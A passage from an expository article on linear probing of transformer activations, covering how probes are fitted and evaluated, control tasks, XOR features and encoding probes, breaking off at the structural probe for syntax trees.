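# Linear structure of syntactic, factual and behavioural properties in transformer activations

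## Activations, directions and three different claims

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It turns each piece into long lists of numbers, called activations. These numbers result from training, and nobody assigns them a meaning. But a simple statistical tool called a linear probe can often recover information from them, such as whether a word is a plural noun, the latitude of a city, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. To build a probe, a researcher leaves the model unchanged, collects its activations on many labelled examples and fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation alone.

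The properties fall into three groups. Syntactic properties concern grammar, such as a word's part of speech, whether a noun is singular or plural, or which word is the subject of a verb. Factual properties concern the world, such as where a place is, what a country's capital is, or whether a statement is true. Behavioural properties concern the model's own output, such as whether it is about to refuse, flatter the user or make something up. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists reports of linear structure in all three groups, from plural endings and the release dates of books to refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It is easier to tell whether the classifier in such a report works than what the report establishes about the model.

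### From text to activations

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and assigns each one a vector of 768 numbers, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). A second vector of the same length marks the token's position in the text, and the model adds the two.

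From then on every token has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified:

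h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the blocks so far have added. An activation, in what follows, is the vector for one token at one layer.

An attention block consists of several heads. Each head multiplies the residual vector by three matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. A fourth matrix turns the result back into a full-length vector, which the head adds to the residual stream. An MLP block multiplies the vector by one matrix, adds a constant, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies by a second matrix to return to full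 length. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers usually say that the blocks "read from" and "write to" the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 on the Transformer Circuits Thread. This description is slightly simplified. It leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues treat as approximately part of the neighbouring matrices, and some newer designs run several streams in parallel, with sixteen in *xHC* (2026). Although the blocks add their updates to the stream, the network as a whole is not linear, because each update depends nonlinearly on its input.

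Every block starts by multiplying a vector by a matrix, which measures the vector along a set of fixed directions, one for each row of the matrix. If a property lies along a single direction, the next block can detect it in one step, which is a good reason to look for directions. Single coordinates are less promising, because nothing in the residual stream distinguishes them from other directions.

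### Directions, scores and hyperplanes

Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers, and that four nouns produced the invented values below.

| Word | Activation | Label | Score along (2, −1) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 2) | singular | 0 | −1 |
| dogs | (3, 1) | plural | 5 | 2 |
| tree | (4, 5) | singular | 3 | −1 |
| trees | (6, 4) | plural | 8 | 2 |

No cut-off on either number alone separates the plurals from the singulars. The first number, for example, is 1 for *dog*, 3 for *dogs*, 4 for *tree* and 6 for *trees*. The weight vector w = (2, −1) combines the two numbers through a dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The score for *dogs* is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. The score for *trees* is 8, and the singulars score 0 and 3, so both plurals are above a threshold of 4 and both singulars are below it.

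A linear classifier's weight vector, w, is a direction in the space of activations, and an activation's dot product with w is its score along that direction. With two numbers per activation and a threshold of 4, the points that score exactly 4 form a straight line at right angles to w. With three numbers they would form a plane, and with 768 a flat surface of 767 dimensions, called a hyperplane. The classifier labels activations on one side of this boundary "plural" and those on the other "singular".

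Stacking several weight vectors into a matrix W lets us compute several scores at once as Wh. This is a linear map, so doubling h doubles the output. An affine map adds a fixed shift b, giving Wh + b. Moving the threshold of the classifier above into the shift gives the affine map 2x − y − 4. The sign of its output is the classifier's answer.

### Word vectors and the first probes

In the table, the step from *dog* to *dogs* equals the step from *tree* to *trees*, so dogs − dog + tree lands exactly on trees. In 2013 researchers found real regularities of this kind. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined the vectors that a language model had learned for its input words, and king − man + woman came out very close to queen. Arithmetic of this sort answered almost 40% of their grammatical analogy questions. Mikolov, Chen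 and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built a test of 19,544 questions, more than half of them syntactic. To find the word that is to *small* as *biggest* is to *big*, they computed biggest − big + small and looked for the nearest word vector, leaving the words of the question out of the search. (Otherwise *small* itself could win.)

The regularities were inconsistent. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogies of this form but less than 30% on a larger benchmark. Each word also had one fixed vector, whereas a transformer's activation for a word changes with the sentence around it.

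The other precursor comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, or "probe", to each of many layers of a network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. No layer can add information about the photograph that the pixels lacked, but the layers change its format so that a linear classifier can use more of it. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a dump of its raw computer code, which contains at least as much information but takes a person much longer to interpret.

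They also passed images of handwritten digits through an untrained network, and its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore do well on activations that reflect no learning. For language, Barez and colleagues trace the spread of probing to a run of studies that began in 2015 and flourished until about 2019. They stress that researchers still have to ask what conclusions the presence of information in a network supports.

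### Decodable, represented, used

Researchers who say that a model "linearly represents" a property may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The least demanding claim is that the property is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe predicts it on new examples better than suitable baselines do. This claim concerns what an outside observer can read off. A tree's age is linearly decodable from its rings, since the number of rings gives the age in years, but nothing in the tree has the function of representing its age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses tree rings as an example of information that requires no cognitive system.

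A further claim is that the model represents the property as a direction. This means that one fixed vector's contribution to the activation grows with the strength of the property and adds to the contributions of other properties. The linear representation hypothesis is the general version of this idea. The table shows why a successful probe does not establish this. With a threshold of 0, the weights (1, −1) separate singular from plural just as well as (2, −1) do, but only (2, −1) is the step that turns a singular into its plural. A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the property, as a word's frequency does with its part of speech.

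The property may also have a different shape. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so seven linear probes could identify the day without error, even though no single direction would order the days from Monday to Sunday.

Decoding also doesn't measure how much of the activation a property accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports on a speech model tuned to identify speakers. Probes recovered phonetic features from its top layers with non-trivial accuracy, but those features contributed almost nothing when the experimenters tried to reconstruct the activations from a list of features.

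The liquid in a thermometer rises with the temperature, and the instrument's function is to indicate temperature. A warm rock also carries information about temperature but lacks that function, a contrast that *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) discusses. If the boiler runs on a timer instead of a thermostat, the thermometer still represents the temperature, but the heating system does not use its reading.

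The claim that a model uses a representation is causal, meaning that changing the representation changes the output. Information can remain in the residual stream from earlier processing without any later block using it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small transformers trained on sequences of brackets. Probes can read the depth of nesting, but removing the directions they found has almost no effect on performance. A model can also use information that a linear probe cannot decode, just as a computer with the right key can use an encrypted file whose contents no simple decoder could recover. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that a model ignores a property.

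People disagree about which of these deserves the word "representation". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish representations as information, as usable and as used, and hold that each notion suits different research. Linear decodability is their standard example of usability, because a linear decoder stands in for what a later part of the system could plausibly extract. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses stricter criteria, proposed by the philosopher Harding in 2023, under which nothing counts as a representation unless the system uses the information to perform its task. Keeping use separate seems more practical here, if only because a probe cannot show that the system uses the information.

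### Changing an activation

That evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation while the model runs and observes the output. Interventions take three basic forms.

One way to change an activation h is to add a multiple of a direction v, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. In the table, adding (2, −1) to the activation of *dog* gives (3, 1), the activation of *dogs*. If real activations followed this pattern exactly, the model should continue as though the input had been *dogs*.

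Another is to project a direction out, which means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it: h − (h·w / w·w)w. Every activation then scores 0 along w. Projecting out (2, −1) sends *dog* and *dogs* to the same point, (1, 2), and *tree* and *trees* to (2.8, 5.6), so singular and plural no longer differ. The choice of direction matters, because projecting out (1, −1), which classified the words equally well, leaves *dog* at (1.5, 1.5) and *dogs* at (2, 2). If a real model's output stays the same after such a removal, the model may still use the property, because a second copy can survive elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note.

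*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes patching as overwriting activations in one run of a model with activations stored from the same model's run on a different input. Patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt, but at one layer and one token substitutes the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. Replacing a whole activation swaps everything it contains, not only the property under study. A narrower version replaces only the component along a probe's direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

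## How a linear probe works and what its accuracy measures

Intervening on a direction requires finding it first, usually by fitting a probe. Like any classifier, a probe can be accurate for the wrong reasons, and some of these are more of a concern because the activation vectors have so many dimensions.

### From labelled texts to a score

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations distinguish rhetorical questions ("Who would ever agree with this?") from questions that ask for information. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter, 2,332 of them labelled rhetorical. They ran each question, together with the tweet before it, through two openly available models and stored the activations. They fitted their probes on 3,200 questions, used 797 to choose between settings and kept 1,000 for the final test.

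Each text yields one activation per token per layer, so the researcher has to pick a token and a layer. For a property of a single word, such as its part of speech, the natural choice is the word itself. For a property of a whole sentence, many researchers use the last token, because attention in these models only reaches backwards and so only the last token's activation can depend on the complete text. Another option is to average over all tokens. Yao and colleagues found that in the deeper layers the last token usually gave the better score and averages gave less stable results.

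In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a patching experiment to decide which token's activation to take. The results led them to the end of each statement, where they chose the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected only which word it was, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

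Researchers usually choose a layer by fitting a probe at every layer and comparing the scores. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does this with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts and tests on each part a probe fitted to the other four. The best of many scores is partly due to luck, so it tends to overstate the probe's accuracy. With 100 balanced test examples and no signal, a probe's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 30 independent attempts would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is safer to choose the layer on one set of examples and report the score on another. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a search for signs of correctness in the activations of diffusion language models, states that its best-layer scores lack this safeguard.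 It does keep all attempts at one problem in the same fold, so a probe's score cannot be inflated by testing it on problems from its training data.

### Two ways to find the direction

Logistic regression, the standard method, converts a score into a probability that the label is positive:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b step by step to minimise

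loss = sum over examples of −log p(correct label) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to a correct label. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

The difference in means needs no fitting. If μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones, then

w = μ₊ − μ₋

and the threshold can lie halfway between the scores of the two averages. There is also a corrected version:

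w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary around the average of their own class. Multiplying the probe's direction by the inverse of Σ turns it away from the directions in which activations vary most. Marks and Tegmark point out that the corrected version is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s.

The four nouns in the previous section show how these methods differ. Their invented activations were (1, 2) for *dog*, (3, 1) for *dogs*, (4, 5) for *tree* and (6, 4) for *trees*. The singulars average (2.5, 3.5) and the plurals (4.5, 2.5), so the difference in means is (2, −1), exactly the step from each singular to its plural. But the step from *dog* to *tree*, (3, 3), is not at right angles to (2, −1), so the score also depends on the noun. *Tree* scores 3 points more than *dog* although both are singular.

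Logistic regression removes the leak. When a hyperplane can separate the classes and the penalty is negligible, the direction that logistic regression learns approaches the one with the widest gap between them. Here that direction is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (3, 3). The gap is about 2.1 units wide along (1, −1) and only 0.9 along (2, −1). The corrected difference in means also gives (1, −1), once we add a tiny constant to the diagonal of Σ to make it invertible.

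Marks and Tegmark make the same point using a hypothetical truth direction instead of a plural direction. The difference in means finds the direction along which the property changes, even though logistic regression finds a better boundary between the classes. The plain and corrected directions coincide when the variation within each class is equally large in every direction or, more generally, when variation along the difference in means is uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it.

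The difference in means has its own weakness, because it relies on other features being balanced across the labels. If our sample had one *dogs* and two *trees* as plurals, and two *dog* and one *tree* as singulars, the plural average would be (5, 3) and the singular average (2, 3). Their difference, (3, 0), is the plural step plus a third of the step from *dog* to *tree*. The singular *tree* scores 12 along (3, 0), higher than the plural *dogs*, which scores 9. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference in means depends only on the two class centres, while logistic regression uses every training activation.

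### Accuracy, AUROC and recall

Accuracy, the share of test examples that a probe labels correctly, means little until we know how common each label is. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether a logistic probe could tell from GPT-2's activations whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The probe was right 81.21% of the time, but always giving the most common answer was right 78.33% of the time.

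AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank examples, without any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three positives score 9, 7 and 4, and five negatives score 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which makes 15 pairs. The 9 is higher than all five negatives, the 7 is higher than four and the 4 is higher than three, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The result depends on which pairs the researcher compares. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* ranks only attempts at the same problem against each other, so a probe that merely distinguished easy problems from hard ones would do no better than chance.

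A probe used as an alarm does need a threshold. Recall is the share of positives that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that do. If we accept a false-positive rate of 20%, we can set the threshold just above 5, which catches the positives that scored 9 and 7 and gives a recall of two thirds. If we accept no false positives, the threshold must be above 8, and recall drops to one third.

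For rare behaviours the false-positive rate matters more than AUROC suggests. Take 100,000 texts of which 100 are positive, and a probe with 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the positives and raises 999 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve is genuine, even though such a probe could have an AUROC of 0.99. (When the property is a number, such as a latitude, the probe is a regression, and the usual measure is R², the share of the variance that it predicts.)

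Two probes with similar AUROCs may rank texts quite differently. Yao and colleagues compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and 0.95 for the two noun directions above. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which minimises a slightly different loss, gave almost the same direction. The difference in means had a cosine with these trained probes mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter questions, and of about 0.5 on a second collection from Reddit. On Reddit, the trained probes had only slightly better AUROCs than the difference in means. But of the questions that either the difference in means or a trained probe ranked in the most rhetorical fifth, only about a quarter were ranked there by both.

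On the Twitter data, the trained probes did better, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.9 against roughly 0.8. That advantage can disappear when the style of the text changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares both methods on medical questions written in several styles. The gaps are small except in one style, where the difference in means is better in all four models, by 0.07 on average. This is probably because logistic regression adapts its direction to the variation in the training texts, and other texts vary differently. For the same reason, Marks and Tegmark apply the covariance correction only to test data from the same distribution as the training data.

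### Fitting random labels

Perfect accuracy on the training data is not evidence of linear structure at the numbers of dimensions and training examples usual in probing. For any three points in a plane that are not on one line, a straight line can separate the two classes under all eight ways of assigning two labels. More generally, a hyperplane in d dimensions can separate any two-class labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position, a condition that excludes coincidences such as three points on a line.

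This follows from counting equations and unknowns. Suppose we require a score of exactly +1 for every point with one label and −1 for every point with the other. Each point then gives one linear equation, w·h + b = ±1, in d + 1 unknowns (the d entries of w, and b). With no more than d + 1 points, the equations always have a solution.

Activations commonly contain 4,096 numbers. If we collect activations for 2,000 texts and choose each label by coin toss, we have 2,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns (4,096 weights and a bias). Infinitely many probes then fit the random labels perfectly, but each will be right only about half the time on new texts. Probes can still fit random labels when there are somewhat more texts than dimensions. With 8,194 texts, which is 2(d + 1) for d = 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate the two classes for exactly half of all possible labellings.

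Researchers therefore report scores on held-out data, though a careless split can make even these misleading. The discussion under the 2024 LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* produced an explanation for one such case, in which some probes trained on 2,400 statements about cities, with activations of 5,120 numbers, scored below 50% on the remaining 600. Suppose that half of the statements mentioning India, across all 3,000, are true. If the random split puts more of the true ones in the training set, it leaves more of the false ones for the test set. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth will then be wrong more often than right on the test statements about India.

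Regularisation, the penalty λ‖w‖² in the loss, limits how well a probe can fit chance patterns in its training data. A probe needs only small weights to detect a property that shifts activations by a large and consistent amount. Separating random labels relies on small chance differences, which need large weights, so the penalty makes random labels harder to fit. Yao and colleagues also reduced each activation to its scores along the 64 directions in which the activations varied most. With only 65 unknowns and 3,200 training examples, the probe is much less able to fit chance patterns.

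### Control tasks

Most words in held-out sentences also appear in the probe's training data. A probe could therefore score well on those sentences by identifying each word from its activation and assigning that word's usual part of speech, even if the model did not represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this ability separately.

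Their data used 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word, they drew one tag at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If the draw makes *table* an adverb, it is labelled an adverb in every sentence. These labels don't depend on grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

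Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the wide use of transformers. They compared linear probes with MLP probes, which put a layer of nonlinear units between the activation and the answer.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
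| MLP, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The ordinary linear probe's selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so its extra power went almost entirely into memorising. Cutting it to ten units barely lowers its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly sets numbers to zero during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, left the large MLP's selectivity at 4.1. But the linear probe also memorised a lot, as it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

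On a harder task, identifying the word on which another word grammatically depends, the large MLP was slightly less accurate on the real labels (92.3%) than on arbitrary ones (93.0%). Hewitt and Liang still say an MLP may be the right probe for this task, because it was the most accurate even after tuning for selectivity and some of the information may not be linearly available.

Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. The linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this to guess their parts of speech.

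### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a probe that reads out structure and one that learns the task. They treat probing as the estimation of mutual information, the amount by which an activation R reduces uncertainty about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before we see the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We can't compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average value of −log₂ p(correct tag) is never lower than H(T | R). Subtracting that average from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the tag, and the probe with the lowest average gives the tightest bound. On this view, deliberately restricting a probe only makes the estimate worse.

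Pimentel and colleagues draw a further consequence from this argument. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and if no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, no information is lost either, because the sentence can in principle be reconstructed from its activations. The activations of any such model therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would measure a property of the language and not of the model.

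The experiments compared multilingual BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, with a baseline, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English the tags had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe on fastText left 0.39 bits and one on BERT left 0.23, so context removed another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it left 0.13 bits more uncertainty than fastText. The true gain from context cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, because with limited training data some vectors make a tag easier to learn than others.

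That last result is evidence against using mutual information as the measure. The two kinds of vector differed in how easily a probe could extract the tag, and this is also what matters for the model's next layer, which can perform only a limited number of operations on the vector. Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a rigorous measure of ease of extraction. Linear decodability is a crude measure of it, and minimum description length, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, is a finer one. Barez and colleagues explain that minimum description length takes into account a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, so a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

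Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. *Love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. Selecting probes for high selectivity favours those that memorise badly, and they see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning words is a large part of learning a language. This objection is fair if the question is what a model knows about language, but the accuracy of a probe that has stored the tags of several thousand separate words doesn't show that a direction stands for "verb" in general.

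A probe's accuracy on a control task can also depend on the activations, although Hewitt and Liang designed theirs so that only the probe could learn it. Li and colleagues ran a similar task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. On the copy, a logistic probe's accuracy on the random tags fell from 48.75% to 35.76%, and an MLP's from 69.58% to 45.71%. Trained activations evidently make words easier to tell apart, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation.

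Selectivity can be misleading, as it is for their own method, in which GPT-2 itself answers the question with the help of a trained prefix. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three probes, at 19.8 against 40.8 for logistic regression. On the random network, however, it scored 13.14% on real tags, hardly better than always naming the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that the prefix learned very little by itself. Selectivity is still useful as a warning of how accurate a given probe could be on given activations through word recognition alone, but it does not show that the probe got its real score that way.

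### Untrained models and confounded labels

The random copy of GPT-2 also serves as a baseline. On real tags, the logistic probe scored 89.56% with the trained model and 38.84% with the random one, so most of what the probe could read came from training. But 38.84% is three times the score from always guessing the most common tag. Even random layers give the same word similar vectors in different sentences, which the probe can use to predict the word's tag.

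Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline scored 96.3%, almost level with ELMo's second layer at 96.6%. Their result differs greatly from Li and colleagues' because they randomised only the layers that mix in context and kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything. Comparing the second layer with Hewitt and Liang's baseline therefore shows what the contextual layers add to good word vectors, which by accuracy alone is almost nothing. But the baseline's selectivity was only 20.6, against 31.4 for the second layer, so the probe could use word identity much more heavily on the baseline.

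Comparisons with an untrained model or a control task cannot rule out that a probe relies on another property the model represents that correlates with the real labels. For example, frequent words tend to be familiar and learned early in life, so a probe for the age at which people learn a word could rely entirely on the word's frequency. The control task's random labels are unrelated to frequency, so the probe would do badly on that task and its selectivity would look high. *Where meaning lives* (2026) probes for such word properties and reports selectivity, but acknowledges that its analyses cannot fully separate them. Leask and Al Moubayed, who also warn of spurious correlations, rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, which gives researchers specific texts to inspect.

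A more direct remedy is to test the probe on data where the suspected correlation no longer holds. *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, whose probes detect errors, leaves one type of error out of the training data and tests on that type. Yao and colleagues trained probes on the Twitter questions and tested them on the Reddit ones, and the reverse. AUROC stayed around 0.7 to 0.8, so the probes did not depend entirely on features specific to one site. But the probe trained on the other site and the probe trained on the test site often shared less than a fifth of their top-ranked questions. Some probes responded more to rhetorical stance within a longer argument, while others responded more to the phrasing of the question itself. Success on new data therefore rules out some confounds but does not show that rhetorical questions have a single direction.

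### Arbitrary combinations

The hardest case for interpreting probes involves a property that nobody would expect a model to represent, because it has no obvious use. Suppose the name "Alice" or "Bob" appears before a product review, a is true if the name is Alice, and b is true if the review is positive. The exclusive or, a XOR b, is true when exactly one of a and b is true, which happens when a negative review follows "Alice" or a positive review follows "Bob".

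If the activations contained only one direction for a and one for b, no linear probe could decode a XOR b. The four combinations would form the corners of a parallelogram, with the "true" cases at two opposite corners and the "false" cases at the other two. The centre of the parallelogram is the midpoint of both pairs, so it would have to lie on both sides of any straight boundary that separated them. A linear probe could still decode "Alice and positive", because a line can separate one corner from the other three.

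*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that probes for such XORs succeeded on LLaMA-2-13B, although its author had expected them to fail. One commenter got weaker results with the Alice and Bob reviews on a different model, where probes reached over 90% for the name and for the sentiment but at most 75% for their XOR. The right baseline for the XOR is 75% rather than 50%, because a probe that decodes "Alice or positive" agrees with the XOR on three of the four combinations, even if the model doesn't represent the XOR.

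There are roughly two explanations for the successes. Some XORs may be useful, for instance those that combine a feature with the presence of the word "not". Or they may be by-products of other computations. If the same attention heads and neurons help to compute a and b, the vector for "positive" will differ slightly according to the name. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, we have

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

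so any systematic effect that occurs only when both features are present, and that lies along its own direction, supplies the missing term ab. A linear probe can do the rest.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network with one nonlinear layer to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. For each input, every neuron learned one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. The neurons therefore fall into four groups for any two inputs: A has the positive weight for both, B1 for the first only, B2 for the second only and C for neither. If we ignore interference from the other inputs, the groups' outputs are as follows.

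| Two inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A + C − B1 − B2) gives the AND. But (B1 + B2 − 2C)/0.15 gives the XOR, which the network was not trained to compute, and other weights give any other truth table for the two inputs. A successful XOR probe would correctly show that XOR can be decoded from this network, but it would be quite misleading as evidence of what the network was trained to do.

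This could make probes for sensible properties fail on new kinds of text. Suppose a is the truth of a statement, b is "about geography", and no training text is about geography. Then b is always 0 in training, so a and a XOR b have identical labels and a probe may use both directions. On geographical texts b is 1, so a XOR b is the opposite of a, and its direction shifts the probe's score the wrong way. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, and the probe is their sum, true and false statements about geography get the same score on average, so the probe cannot distinguish them.

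Probes in practice generalise better than that, probably because features differ in strength. Suppose the feature a shifts the activation by 1 unit and the XOR shifts it by only half a unit. The gap between true and false statements then shrinks from 1.25 on the training topics to 0.75 on geography, but the probe still ranks true statements above false ones. Regularisation also helps. In Newgas's table, reading the XOR with no constant term requires squared weights that sum to about 267, compared with 46 for reading the first input alone, so a probe penalised for large weights tends to favour the simple feature. Training on texts that vary in topic is a better protection.

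### Predicting activations from properties

All the scores so far measure how well activations predict a property. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen and colleagues instead use an encoding probe, which predicts the activation from a list of known properties. They measure each property's contribution by how much worse the prediction gets without it. Neuroscientists have long analysed brain recordings in this way.

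With both properties, the method predicts the activations of the four nouns exactly. Each activation is (1, 2), plus (2, −1) if the word is plural, plus (3, 3) if it is a tree. Without the plural property, 22% of the variance is unexplained, and without the tree property, 78% is. An ordinary probe can decode either property without error, so its accuracy doesn't reveal this difference.

Shen and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, and measured unexplained variance (1 − R²) on held-out data. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, at the best layer for each. These figures are not comparable, since the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. When they removed each kind of information from the encoding probe, they found that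 speech sounds contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did.

The method can also test whether syntax is decodable only as a side effect of words. Shen and colleagues predicted BERT's activations from a block of lexical features (a fastText vector of 100 numbers for each word) and a block of syntactic features, including part of speech, grammatical relation and depth in the sentence's tree. Removing the syntactic block made the prediction worse even with the word vectors still in place, so they conclude that the decodability of syntax is not just a side effect of words. That conclusion holds only as far as fastText captures the words. A linear classifier on the fastText vectors gets the part of speech right 62.8% of the time, so the part-of-speech labels may partly supply information about words that the vectors lack. Tree depth and position in the sentence are better evidence,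 because the word vectors predict almost nothing about them.

Removing the lexical block did more damage than removing the syntactic one, both in BERT and in the two speech models the researchers compared. Part of this gap comes from the size of the blocks. Compressing the speech model's word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 reduced the lexical contribution to about 57% of its original value, and compressing them to 10 reduced it to about 29%. The researchers therefore put more trust in comparisons of the same block across models than in rankings of different blocks within one model.

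## Parts of speech, grammatical roles and sentence structure

A probe can predict a word's part of speech from that word's activation alone, and it can do well just by recognising the word. Control tasks measure this shortcut. Grammatical roles are a harder test because the same word can have different roles. For example, *cats* is the subject of "cats chase mice" and the object of "mice chase cats".

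Linguists often record grammatical roles in a dependency tree, in which every word except one attaches to another word, its head, by a labelled link. In "Cats in cities chase mice", the verb *chase* has no head and is the root of the tree. *Cats* attaches to *chase* as its subject, and *mice* as its object. *Cities* attaches to *cats* as a modifier, and *in* attaches to *cities*. This analysis follows Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme used in most of the experiments below.

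A label such as "subject" describes a relation between two words, so the probe needs more than one activation. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) introduced edge probing, in which the researcher marks the relevant words and the probe predicts the label. Probes on four language models showed strong representations of syntax, but only small improvements over word vectors without context on tasks about meaning. Marking the words gives the probe part of the answer. The results therefore don't show whether the activations also contain the syntax tree, which specifies which words attach to which.

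### From tree distances to a matrix

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, framed the search for syntax trees in activations as a question about distances. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. These distances determine the tree, because words at distance 1 are directly linked. So if distances between activations matched distances in the tree, we could reconstruct the tree from the activations.

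Activations also carry much that has nothing to do with syntax, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix B and measures distance in the result:

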